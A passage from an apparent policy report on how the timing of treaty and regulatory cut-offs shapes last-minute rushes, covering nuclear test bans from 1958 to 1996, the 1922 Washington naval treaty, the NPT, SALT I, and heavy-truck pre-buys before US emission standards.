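The laboratory directors gave this argument some factual support. Agnew testified in 1977 that the Soviet Union had conducted many more megaton tests over the previous ten years. Batzel thought the Soviets had already completed the tests for the new missiles they were deploying. Agnew wanted to delay ratification until the two sides had agreed to reduce their missiles and conventional forces and the military had confirmed that it needed no new types of large warhead.

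McGiffert replied that a ceiling on large tests most harms the side that depends on large warheads. He argued that in the long run it would help American missiles survive an attack in their silos. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had opposed a threshold in 1974, now supported ratification as long as the United States kept up its laboratories, permitted tests and monitoring of Soviet explosions. When Pell asked whether the Soviet Union would suffer more from the treaty, Starbird answered that officials debated this periodically but did not know enough about Soviet plans to say.

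The critics were probably right about the first few years, because a country that has already tested its next generation of warheads loses little when tests stop. Later, the restriction constrained the Soviet Union too. It had been setting off about one megaton-size explosion a year on Novaya Zemlya, and those ended after March 1976.

The American tests also weaken the charge that the treaty kept the United States behind. For twenty-one months the country could lawfully test weapons of any size underground, yet none of its twelve large tests exceeded a megaton. Two years may have been too short to design a very large warhead from scratch, but the laboratories had fired devices of a megaton or more as recently as November 1971. They used the time for warheads of a few hundred kilotons, the size their missiles needed.

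## Testing before other nuclear test bans

In 1958 the American weapons laboratories had ten weeks' notice of a halt to nuclear testing, and the United States carried out forty tests before the halt began. The rush to test in 1974–76 therefore had a precedent. Other test bans led to smaller rushes or none.

### The ten weeks before the 1958 moratorium

In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered on 22 August to withhold all American tests for a year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban. He said his negotiators would be ready by 31 October. The offer did not restrict American tests before negotiations began, and it would lapse if the Soviet Union, which had paused its tests in March, resumed them.

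The prospect of a moratorium had already enlarged that summer's test series in the Pacific. Ogle (1985) reports in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the laboratories had planned 24 or 25 tests and carried out some 35. Ogle led the test division at Los Alamos and took part in most of the events he describes. According to Meade's *Hardtack I* (2022), officials feared that a moratorium would hold back weapon development, and Eisenhower reluctantly allowed 35 tests in the hope that they would yield enough data for development to continue. The Atomic Energy Commission reported that the Livermore laboratory tested a thermonuclear device weighing only 218 pounds that July, as part of research that the Commission had moved up at short notice in case testing stopped.

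Alfred Starbird, who nineteen years later objected to the word "accelerated", was then directing the Commission's weapons programme. That spring he had worried that rushing too many tests would make the United States look too eager for a moratorium. The announcement removed that worry, and the same day he telephoned the laboratories to ask what they could test in Nevada by 31 October. He then told them to fire as many useful shots as possible, even if that meant postponing research, development and production.

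A week later Eisenhower approved a fairly modest list of tests. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, McCone (1958) asked for nine nuclear tests, six of them already planned for that autumn, and up to seven safety tests. A safety test checks that a weapon will not produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive goes off by accident. He wrote that certain tests would be "essential to the advancement of our weapons technology". The list kept growing, and by 30 October the laboratories had carried out 19 weapons-development tests and 18 safety tests in Nevada. The other three of the forty were high-altitude explosions over the South Atlantic.

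According to Ogle, the earlier plan for the autumn was eleven tests, so 26 of the 37 in Nevada were extra. Some of these must have been brought forward from a series due in the spring of 1959, for which Starbird had been planning about fifteen tests. The rest were probably either new or brought forward from after that series.

Ogle calls the operation "wild". The laboratories fired devices in tunnels, on towers and under balloons, and sometimes swapped sites to save time. On the last afternoon the weather could have carried a damaging blast towards Las Vegas, so the crew postponed the final test until late evening and then until two in the morning. Starbird consulted the State Department and cancelled it because the talks in Geneva were due to open a few hours later, and at midnight the device was still hanging from its balloon. When Starbird asked for plans to continue testing in case the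 Soviet Union did, Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered that it was time to stop and take stock.

Ten weeks was too short for some tests. Five of the nine on McCone's list were below one kiloton, and the largest was 20 kilotons. The Defense Department had also wanted a high-yield test of a missile warhead in the Pacific, but the test was already behind schedule when Eisenhower refused it. Ogle says the warhead entered service a few years later without a nuclear test. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be sceptical when a laboratory calls a last test essential.

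### Soviet tests up to 3 November

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September. *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* (Bergkvist and Ferm, 2000), a Swedish list of all known nuclear explosions, shows 19 Soviet tests on Novaya Zemlya between then and 25 October. Two more followed at a missile range on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened. Britain carried out four tests between 22 August and 23 September.

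In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said on 7 November that the late Soviet tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too. Khrushchev had agreed to the date for negotiations but not to a moratorium, so the late tests had not broken a promise. In mid-October, Britain had already accused the Soviet Union of presenting the United Nations with an ultimatum by threatening to go on testing, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Great Britain Accuses Russians Of 'Stampeding' UN on H-Tests* (1958).

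It is hard to tell whether the Soviet tests were a rush to beat the deadline or an attempt to catch up. In the six months when the Soviet Union was not testing, the United States and Britain carried out 51 tests, by a count from Bergkvist and Ferm's list, so Soviet laboratories would have had reason to resume even without the 31 October deadline. But nineteen tests in under four weeks is very fast, and the Soviet Union carried out no more for almost three years after 3 November.

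The Soviet pause in March had itself followed eleven tests in four weeks. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called it "peculiar" that Moscow should renounce testing just after a series of unprecedented intensity. A government that decides when to announce its own halt can finish its tests first, so it needs no lead time. Counting only the tests between an announcement and a deadline would miss that kind of rush.

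Worldwide, there were 116 nuclear explosions in 1958, more than twice as many as the year before, and none in 1959.

### Why 1963 brought no last-minute rush

The largest bursts of nuclear testing in history came in 1961 and 1962, but there was no deadline to beat. Negotiations had reached a stalemate when the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, as the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* recounts. It began on 1 September. President Kennedy ordered American tests in response, and each side's tests became a reason for the other to test. In 1962 the Soviet Union carried out 79 tests and the United States 96.

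The Soviet Union may still have rushed to some extent. Miners had started five tunnels for underground tests on Novaya Zemlya in May 1960. Khalturin and colleagues report that three of them were late because talks on a ban were under way and the site put almost all its resources into completing the atmospheric tests. Digging resumed in August 1963, just before the signing of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests everywhere except underground. This order of work makes sense for a country that expects to lose the right to test in the atmosphere but not underground. It explains why the tunnels were late, but it is weak evidence about why the Soviet Union tested so much in those two years, since the 1961 series began when a treaty looked remote.

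The last Soviet atmospheric test was on 25 December 1962, seven months before the treaty. Bergkvist and Ferm list no Soviet tests of any kind in 1963 and only four American ones in the atmosphere, all about the safe transport and storage of weapons. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same, which amounted to a standstill. The negotiators met on 15 July and finished in ten days. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Weapon Test Bans* (2017), the treaty opened for signature on 5 August and entered into force on 10 October. None of the three signatories carried out an atmospheric test during this nine-week lead time.

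Both sides had just finished very large test series, so they had less to gain from more tests, and nine weeks was too little time to organise them. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States needed until the following spring to prepare a full atmospheric series. The laboratories also had a good lawful alternative, because they could continue testing underground. The United States carried out 43 underground tests in 1963 and 45 in 1964.

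The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty after Kennedy's administration agreed to four safeguards, one of which was to stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. This prepared the military for the treaty's possible collapse without adding any explosions. In 1974, by contrast, the weapons agencies wanted time to test before the limit applied.

### The Joint Chiefs' advice in 1977

When President Carter considered a ban on all nuclear tests, the Joint Chiefs took the same approach as in 1974. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980), they told the Secretary of Defense on 1 March 1977 that a full ban was not in the country's interest. If the President negotiated one anyway, they wanted testing to continue during the talks and the ban to take effect late enough to complete the tests of "key systems". They also opposed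 any unilateral moratorium and suggested considering expanding the capacity to produce nuclear material.

In May they supplied a ranked list of warhead programmes, so that officials would know which tests to keep if a ban came before the laboratories could run them all. They insisted that the list was for use only if tests had to be dropped and every other way of finding support had failed. But such a list would also help a negotiator who wanted a shorter lead time, because it separates the tests the military most wants from those it could give up.

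The talks failed, so the ban never had an effective date. American testing did not speed up, with 20 tests in 1977, 19 in 1978 and 15 in 1979. The Soviet total rose from 21 in 1976 to 31 in both 1978 and 1979, then fell to 24. The rise could reflect some hurry to test before a ban, but the figures include peaceful explosions, and a rise and fall in annual totals is weak evidence of motive.

### Fifteen American tests that never took place

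In October 1992 Congress passed a version of the quota that some senators had wanted in 1974. An amendment to a spending law stopped American testing for nine months, then allowed up to fifteen tests between July 1993 and the end of September 1996, with no more than five in any year. Most of the permitted tests were meant to improve the safety of existing weapons. After September 1996, the law prohibited testing unless another country tested.

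The United States carried out none of the fifteen tests. President Clinton extended the halt in July 1993. He accepted that more tests could somewhat improve safety and reliability, but thought they would undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing. As Bergkvist and Ferm point out, he made the extension conditional on no other country testing, yet the United States did not resume even after China and France tested. Britain, which relied on the Nevada site, had to stop as well.

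There was also no burst of testing before the halt began. The United States carried out eight tests in 1990, seven in 1991 and six in 1992, the last in September. An allowance for later tests may have reduced the pressure to hurry that summer, but the laboratories also had little warning that the law would pass.

### France and China before the Comprehensive Test Ban

Negotiations on a treaty banning all nuclear explosions began in January 1994. France had stopped testing in 1992, but in June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced eight final tests, to run from September to the following May. He said France needed them to ensure that its weapons were safe and reliable, and to gather data for simulating explosions by computer, which would still be legal once the ban was in place.

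France carried out six tests, five in 1995 and the last in January 1996, when Chirac declared the programme complete. The pace was not especially fast for France, which had tested eight or nine times a year in the second half of the 1980s. It was a rush in the sense that France broke a three-year pause to finish the tests before a ban.

The tests drew strong diplomatic protests. Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors from Paris, and New Zealand tried unsuccessfully to reopen an old case against France at the International Court of Justice. In December 1995 the United Nations General Assembly voted to deplore all current nuclear testing. France stopped two tests short of its plan and officially closed its Pacific test site in 1999. The protests may have persuaded Chirac to finish early, although he said France had the data it needed.

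China carried out two nuclear tests a year from 1994 to 1996. Its government often pointed out that China accounted for only about 2% of the world's nuclear explosions. After a test in June 1996, it announced that it would carry out one more by September, to ensure the safety of its weapons, and then stop. That test took place on 29 July, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September. Japan had frozen most of its grant aid to China in 1995 in protest at the tests.

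China tested nine times from 1992 to 1996, compared with four times in the previous five years, according to Bergkvist and Ferm. This suggests some acceleration, but with so few tests, the difference could partly reflect ordinary variation in the timing of a small programme's tests.

### More time did not mean more tests

| Episode | Time available | Tests in that time |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1958 | 10 weeks | 40 |
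| Soviet Union, 1958 | 10 weeks | 19, and 2 after the talks opened |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | 9 weeks from signing | None in the atmosphere |
| United States, 1974–76 | 21 months | 12 to 24 high-yield tests |
| United States, 1993–96 | 39 months | None of the 15 allowed |
| France, 1995–96 | Nearly 12 months | 6 of the 8 announced |
| China, 1994–96 | 32 months of negotiations | 6 |

The shortest rush, in 1958, had the most tests, but they were much smaller than those of 1975–76, and nearly half were safety tests. The laboratories were also already preparing a Nevada series when Eisenhower made his offer, and the work they could do in ten weeks depended mostly on what they had ready. A longer lead time lets a laboratory dig deep shafts and develop new designs, so it can affect the size and novelty of the tests more than their number.

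The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also went twenty months without testing after the 1958 moratorium expired, even though they were free to test and a treaty might have taken away the chance. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume from the end of 1959, although it would give notice first. But the United States had dismantled much of its testing organisation, and any government that went first would have taken the blame.

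The political damage from testing probably also explains why the United States left its 1993–96 test allowance unused. This damage is part of H, the cost of haste, in the decision rule. In 1958 and 1974 the United States was already testing regularly, so a few more explosions attracted little extra attention. After a pause, even one test stands out as a decision to resume, as France found in 1995. A standstill can therefore discourage a rush, even when it is voluntary and has formally expired, if it has lasted long enough for people to expect it to continue.

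## Arms treaties that counted only what already existed

On 12 November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building battleships at once. His proposal would have left shipyards no time to act first, whereas the test bans of 1958 and 1974 gave weapons laboratories weeks or months. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the SALT I agreement of 1972 also had cut-off dates in the past or within weeks of signing. After such a date, hurrying gains nothing, so governments argue about what existed by then and whether it is fair to favour those who had it.

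### Hughes's plan to stop at once

Hughes argued that continuing work on the capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) then under construction would lead rivals to build more to match them. He proposed that no new ones be built for at least ten years. Under the plan printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the United States would scrap fifteen unfinished capital ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million. Britain would stop work on four. Japan would give up seven, including two for which it had only gathered materials. The plan was harsher than ordinary grandfathering because it did not exempt ships on which money had already been spent.

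The plan's limits were looser for smaller warships. A navy could finish any cruiser, destroyer or submarine whose keel it had laid by 11 November, the day before the speech. But navies could not make parts for replacement ships before authorising the ships, which would have stopped shipyards from stockpiling hull sections and engines for a quick start later. The powers never applied the cut-off to these smaller ships. As New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), reported in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, they failed to agree on how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines each could have.

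Unfinished ships also affected the proposed 5:5:3 ratio between the American, British and Japanese fleets. According to Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, a press report from that November, the Americans based the ratio on existing strength and counted a half-built ship as half its size. This method favoured the United States, which had the most tonnage under construction, and the Japanese experts objected. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes called the work already done "manifestly a part of her naval strength". He was counting the same hulls as both American strength and an American sacrifice.

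A few weeks before the conference, Britain formally ordered four very large battle cruisers, known as the G3 design. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, historians agree that the orders were only bargaining counters and that the Treasury never intended to pay for the ships. Hughes's plan nonetheless credited Britain with giving up 172,000 tons. This was a kind of rush, but its aim was to have ships to give up. An immediate stop prevents a rush after the announcement, but a government that expects negotiations can still start projects beforehand to trade away.

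### Was the Mutsu finished?

Hughes listed the Japanese battleship Mutsu as "launched", which put it among the unfinished ships that Japan had to scrap. A launched ship is afloat but may need many more months of work before the navy commissions it, or takes it into service. Japanese newspapers replied that their navy had already commissioned the Mutsu. Old Tokyo's *Imperial Japanese Navy battleship Mutsu, c. 1925* dates the commissioning to 24 October 1921, nineteen days before Hughes's speech.

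There is little evidence that Japan hurried the ship into service, although the timing looks suspicious. In February, before anyone had called the conference, the British government expected Japan to complete the Mutsu in the middle of 1921, according to Hansard (1921), the record of parliamentary debates, so by that estimate the ship was late. Another article from Old Tokyo describes it as still "nearing completion" at the time of the treaty. The ship could have been both commissioned and unfinished, since a navy decides when to commission a ship and can do so while work continues on board. Commissioning is therefore a poor cut-off, because each government controls the evidence about its own ships.

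By 30 November the conference was deadlocked over the ship. Hughes then met privately with Arthur Balfour and Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the British and Japanese delegations. According to a December report in Papers Past, Kato pleaded for the ship, citing intense feeling in Japan. Hughes was willing to let Japan keep it, but said that the United States and Britain would then have to build ships.

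The argument was now about the balance between the fleets. The Mutsu and its sister ship, the Nagato, reflected the lessons of the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Hughes's plan would have left each country with one recent ship, but he wanted two more for the United States. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable, because its newest battle cruiser, the Hood, was a pre-Jutland design, only partly revised. He asked for two of the G3 ships, but Hughes limited him to new ships of 35,000 tons each. They settled after three days of talks.

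| Country | Additional ships | Ships given up in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mutsu | Settsu |
| United States | Colorado and West Virginia | Delaware and North Dakota |
| Britain | Two new ships of up to 35,000 tons | King George V, Ajax, Centurion and Thunderer |

The British names come from Salmond; Navy General Board lists the Erin instead of the Thunderer. Britain gave up more tonnage than it gained, but it exchanged four old ships for two new ones that Salmond ranked, with the Hood, as the most powerful in the world. When a member of Parliament asked in May 1922 whether the new ships could be postponed, Austen Chamberlain answered that Japan's insistence on keeping the Mutsu had left Britain no alternative (Hansard, 1922).

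A rule that spares finished things can lead to disputes over what counts as finished, and the quarrel over the Mutsu began that way. The three men never settled whether the ship was complete. They bargained over how it would affect the naval balance, and in the end the powers kept five more modern battleships than Hughes had proposed. Bargaining was easier than agreeing on a definition because the sum at stake was large and each side had something to trade.

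The treaty then avoided the definition by naming every capital ship each country could keep. With only seventy ships in five navies, the negotiators could list them all. The text published by the UK Foreign Office (1924) orders the disposal of all other American, British and Japanese capital ships, "built or building", with a few stated exceptions. This approach works for a small number of large, well-known objects, but it would be impractical for cars or factory boilers.

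The powers were to begin disposing of condemned ships only when the treaty came into force. They signed it on 6 February 1922 but did not deposit their ratifications until 17 August 1923. In between, a government might have been tempted to sell a condemned ship abroad. The conference passed a separate resolution on the sale of ships before ratification, according to a contents list from the U.S. Naval War College (1921).

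The freeze did not stop naval competition. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), Ernest May recalls the political scientist Hedley Bull's argument that the limits on battleships stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. An immediate stop prevents a last rush of the limited activity, but the people and money can move to whatever is still allowed.

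### The 1967 line between nuclear and non-nuclear states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and bars all its other members from having nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after that cut-off, and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2016).

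The United States and the Soviet Union submitted their joint draft on 24 August 1967, according to the U.S. State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The cut-off date for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state, 1 January 1967, had passed almost eight months earlier. A government that missed it could still build a bomb outside the treaty, as India showed with its first nuclear explosion in 1974, but it could not become a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

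A cut-off at entry into force would have left two and a half years between the joint draft and the deadline, which some governments might have found tempting. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, officials at Australia's Atomic Energy Commission were confident they could build a weapon "on short notice". Australia's prime minister was also reluctant to give up the nuclear option for as long as twenty-five years. A future cut-off would have given Australia a reason to consider testing a bomb before the deadline, though this doesn't show that it would have raced to do so.

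By choosing the earlier date, the negotiators removed an incentive to rush a test without excluding any country that would have qualified at the signing. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested before 1967, and no other country did so until 1974.

It was also easy to prove who qualified. A secret stockpile does not count without an explosion, which other countries can detect by its seismic waves or fallout. There was never a dispute, like the one over the Mutsu, about whether a bomb such as China's was finished.

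The line was clear, but India was on the wrong side of it and refused to join the treaty. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* explains that India considered the treaty discriminatory because it stopped nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries but let the five add to their own arsenals. India later wanted recognition as a nuclear power, which would have required amending the date, but Article VIII lets any of the five block an amendment.

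The way the negotiators wrote the treaty added to the resentment. The PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest nuclear powers, determined the outcome of the negotiations on its two central articles. According to the Acronym Institute, countries giving up the bomb sought promises in return that the nuclear powers would not attack them and would help them if another country attacked them with nuclear weapons.

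The two groups also had different deadlines. The treaty text reproduced by the International Peace Institute (2010) gives non-nuclear states 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to begin negotiating inspections. They then have eighteen months to bring the resulting agreement into force. The nuclear states promised in Article VI to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race "at an early date", but the treaty sets no deadline for them to disarm.

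In 1921 Hughes could compensate Britain for the Mutsu by allowing it two more battleships. A similar bargain was harder under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because recognising a sixth nuclear state would have encouraged another state to seek the same status.

### Missile launchers that were still under construction

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 they signed an Interim Agreement, part of SALT I, that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. A launcher is a tube on a submarine and usually an underground silo on land. Under Article I, which appears in San Diego State University's *SALT I* (1972), neither country could start building additional fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, five weeks after the signing.

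Each country could finish the silos it had already begun, so whether a silo counted depended on when its construction began. A country could not build a silo in five weeks, but it could start digging one. For submarines, the agreement counted launchers that were in service or under construction on the day of signature. An attached protocol set these numbers at 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. Beyond those numbers, and up to a ceiling, a country could add submarine launchers only by retiring older ones.

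The figures in the protocol were useful because work on a submarine is harder to observe than work on a silo. A satellite can photograph a large excavation, but a hull inside a covered building hall can stay hidden for months. With the figures written down, the two sides did not have to agree on exactly when a submarine under construction counted as existing.

The two countries were expanding their arsenals in different ways during the talks. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Soviet Union had expanded its missile forces dramatically in the years before the agreement and overtaken the United States in land-based missiles. The United States was putting several warheads on each missile. American officials wrote in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) that this would raise the number of Minuteman warheads from about 1,100 to about 2,100, while they had "no plans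 or prospects" for more land-based launchers.

A freeze based on existing numbers gives each side a reason to build while the talks continue. Every silo the Soviet Union started between November 1969 and July 1972 counted towards its permitted total. But its expansion had begun before the talks, so the numbers alone are not enough to show that it hurried. American officials conceded that the Soviet Union might not have intended to exceed that total. If so, the freeze barely constrained it, and Soviet planners had little reason to rush.

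The agreement restricted the Americans even less. It froze the number of launchers but did not limit multiple warheads, so the United States could keep adding them after 1 July.

Americans who looked only at launchers thought the agreement unfair. The United States had 1,710, and *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, puts the Soviet total at 2,348. The officials answered that no American programme could have closed the gap, so the choice was between stopping the Soviet build-up and letting it continue. Congress approved the agreement but, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union.

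### How the three cut-offs compare

| | Washington, 1922 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | SALT I, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted | Capital ships named in the treaty | A nuclear explosion before 1967 | Launchers in service or under construction |
| Time left after the date became known | None | None | At least five weeks for silos |
| Ease of proof | Poor for nearly finished ships | Very good | Good for silos, poorer for submarines |
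| Main complaint | Japan's share of the tonnage | A lasting privilege for five countries | The Soviet lead in launchers |

All three designs left little or no time to act once the date was known, but governments could still have guessed the date and acted earlier. How much they could gain this way depended on how long it took to qualify. A government can order a battleship in a day and start a silo in weeks, but it needs years to develop and explode its first nuclear device, so the 1967 date was safe even against a government that had guessed it well in advance.

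Negotiators choosing a cut-off usually face a trade-off between a milestone that is easy to see and one that is expensive to reach. The start of a project can be easy to see, but starting costs little, so a cut-off based on it encourages token starts like the British G3 orders. Finishing costs much more, but people can disagree about when a project is finished. A nuclear explosion is both expensive and unmistakable, and a milestone with both properties would also help anyone drafting a back-dated cut-off for AI rules.

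Fairness depended more on compensation and duration than on whether the cutoff date lay in the past. According to Papers Past, Japanese newspapers attacked their delegates for accepting less than 70% of the American tonnage, but Japan kept the Mutsu, and its rivals scrapped far more unfinished tonnage. American critics of SALT I could hope for better terms after five years, but India had no such prospect under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995 without changing the 1967 date.

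## Measured rushes before environmental rules

Environmental rules affect thousands of buyers and landowners, whose purchases and felled trees leave records. Economists can use those records to estimate what people would have done without a rule, which is much harder with a dozen nuclear tests.

### Trucks before the 2002 and 2007 standards

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits for new truck engines but not for trucks already on the road. In 2001 it adopted standards for the 2007 model year that cut the limit on soot by 90% and the limit on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, by even more. The EPA expected the standards to add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck in the early years, while analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. A haulage company could avoid the added cost and the unfamiliar engines by buying early, which the industry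 calls a pre-buy.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for a rush to buy before new environmental standards in monthly American sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category, from 1991 to 2015. They could not find a good comparison group, because Canada adopted the same standards at the same time and car sales respond differently to fuel prices and economic growth. Instead, they predicted each month's truck sales from national output, the oil price, the season and the year, and compared the predictions with actual sales. In the seven months before July 2007, which they treat as the effective date, sales were about 4,450 a month above the prediction, or 31% of an average month's sales. In the seven months after it, sales were about 5,200 a month below the prediction.

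The slump is their evidence that buyers moved purchases forward rather than buying more trucks overall. Over seven months, the excess was about 31,000 trucks and the shortfall about 37,000, a difference within the margin of error. Their theory also predicts that the two should match. More expensive trucks eventually mean fewer trucks and higher freight rates, so a company that buys just before the rule expects to earn more from its truck later. Companies keep buying until the surplus of trucks has lowered freight rates enough to cancel that gain. After the deadline, they hold off until the surplus is gone, and the fleet ends up the same size as if nobody had anticipated the rule.

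The match in the data is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model gives each calendar year its own average. Months above the prediction must therefore cancel out against months below it within each year. Eleven of the fourteen months in question fall in 2007, so a high first half of that year would almost automatically produce a low second half. The results also depend on the number of months examined, partly because oil prices rose by 66% in 2007. With five months on each side, the monthly excess is about 2,200 trucks and the shortfall 9,500, compared with 7,400 and 4,000 with six months.

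The effective date of July 2007 is doubtful too. FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not* (2005) warned manufacturers of a boom and bust around a changeover in January 2007. In March 2007 another trade magazine, Heavy Duty Trucking, reported that production had soared in 2006 and that dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines. If January is right, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins may have measured mainly sales of leftover stock and included most of the boom in their 2006 average.

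Other estimates of the rush are larger. Analysts quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking put it at around 55,000 trucks. NADA, the car and truck dealers' association, cites an estimate of 104,077 from a survey by the consultancy NERA. Dealers have an interest in showing that such rules disrupt their market, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins criticise a NERA analysis for not properly accounting for oil prices and economic growth. The 2006 rush was substantial, but estimates of its size differ by a factor of three.

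Lam and Bausell (2007) found a similar rush before earlier standards, which the EPA had moved forward from 2004 to 2002. In their data on American and Canadian heavy trucks from 1992 to 2003, production was 20–23% higher in the six months before the deadline, after allowing for output, fuel prices, truck prices, the season and a steady trend. They did not estimate what happened afterwards, so their study cannot distinguish purchases made early from extra purchases. They also used steel prices to isolate changes in truck prices, but Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins later found that truck prices barely respond to steel prices. They also found no comparably strong spike in sales in 2002, or before the standards of 1998 and 2010.

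Some researchers doubt that these rushes mattered much. ERM (2022), a consultancy, compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found no evidence that the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014 affected manufacturing employment. Kenny Vieth, an analyst at the forecasting firm ACT Research, dismissed the idea that there had been no pre-buys as nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022). Vieth has the better case for 2007, because employment can stay stable during a burst of sales, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered and rejected cars as a comparison group.

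### How much of the benefit the 2007 rush cost

A truck bought early pollutes more than the one its owner would have bought later, and does so for its whole working life. But the surplus of trucks also lowers freight rates, which pushes the oldest and dirtiest trucks into early retirement. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins show that the net effect could be to raise or lower emissions, but they did not estimate it.

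Ignoring the early retirements and assuming that each truck bought early took the place of one built to the new standards gives a rough upper estimate of the loss. At about 14,400 sales a month, 31,000 early purchases would have had the same effect as starting the standards about two months late, 55,000 about four months, and 104,000 about seven. That loss matters, because the EPA expected the standards eventually to prevent 8,300 deaths a year, but it is small for a rule that applies for decades.

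Later data on the whole rule are consistent with a modest loss. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compares the EPA's assumptions with what had happened by 2022 and finds that the agency, which had projected an eventual reduction of 2.6 million tons a year, underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. That error combines errors in sales, scrappage, engine performance and mileage, so the rush can account for only part of it, unless other errors offset its effect.

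### The rush before the 2027 standards

Truck buyers faced another deadline in 2026, while the rule was still changing. *EPA Proposal Could Ease 2027 Truck Costs and Buying Uncertainty* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that in July the EPA proposed to keep a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides for 2027 but revise requirements that manufacturers blamed for high costs. One forecaster had told Heavy Duty Trucking to expect a limited "strategic prebuy" in the second half of the year, and some fleets said they were already buying early.

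Factory capacity then limited the rush. Fisher (2026), in *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*, reported in early September that manufacturers had no more room in their 2026 schedules and that August orders had fallen from their summer highs. Orders placed after that point are a poor measure of the rush, because most would have been for trucks built in 2027.

Uncertainty also made some buyers wait. By October, manufacturers and fleets were revising their plans after late changes to the rule (FleetOwner, *The Great EPA27 Engine Pivot*, 2026). Some fleets wanted new trucks because freight rates were improving, but could not work out what the trucks would cost or when they would be available (Heavy Duty Trucking, *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders*, 2026). Tariffs had also reduced demand (Lockridge, *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November*, 2026). Orders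 recovered in November although the rule was still unclear. *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon* (De Lombaerde, 2026) attributed the recovery to strong freight rates and pent-up demand.

Buyers who thought the government might soften the rule also had less to gain from hurrying. Sales in 2027 should show how many purchases fleets made early, but tariffs and rising freight rates will make the comparison difficult, as oil prices did in 2007.

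### Old power plants that stayed open

The Clean Air Act exempted existing coal-fired power plants from its limits on new ones, so owners could benefit by keeping old plants open. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, explain that under the 1970 law new plants could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in their fuel. From 1977 new plants also had to remove 70–90% of the sulphur dioxide after burning the coal. They draw on Stavins and on a 1993 study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue to conclude that owners extended the lives of old boilers and that emissions fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped.

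Fifteen years after the 1970 law, many generating units were still emitting at least 2.5 pounds per million Btu, more than twice the limit for new ones. Congress eventually singled out 263 of them for regulation. Coal plants last for decades, and many of these units would have been running in 1985 anyway, so 263 is not a count of the units that the exemption kept open. To measure the exemption's effect, a researcher has to estimate when each owner would have closed the plant without it, which depends on fuel prices, demand for electricity and the returns that state regulators allow on new investment.

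Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins cite a 1988 study by Maloney and Brady as evidence that New Source Review delayed the replacement of power plants. They also describe the Gruenspecht effect, named after an economist who argued in 1982 that stricter standards for new cars make used ones more valuable, so people scrap them later. Such delays in replacing old equipment can outlast a rush by many years. The trucks that fleets bought in 2006 eventually wore out, but an open-ended exemption gives owners a reason to keep repairing old equipment.

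### Felling pines before the woodpeckers came

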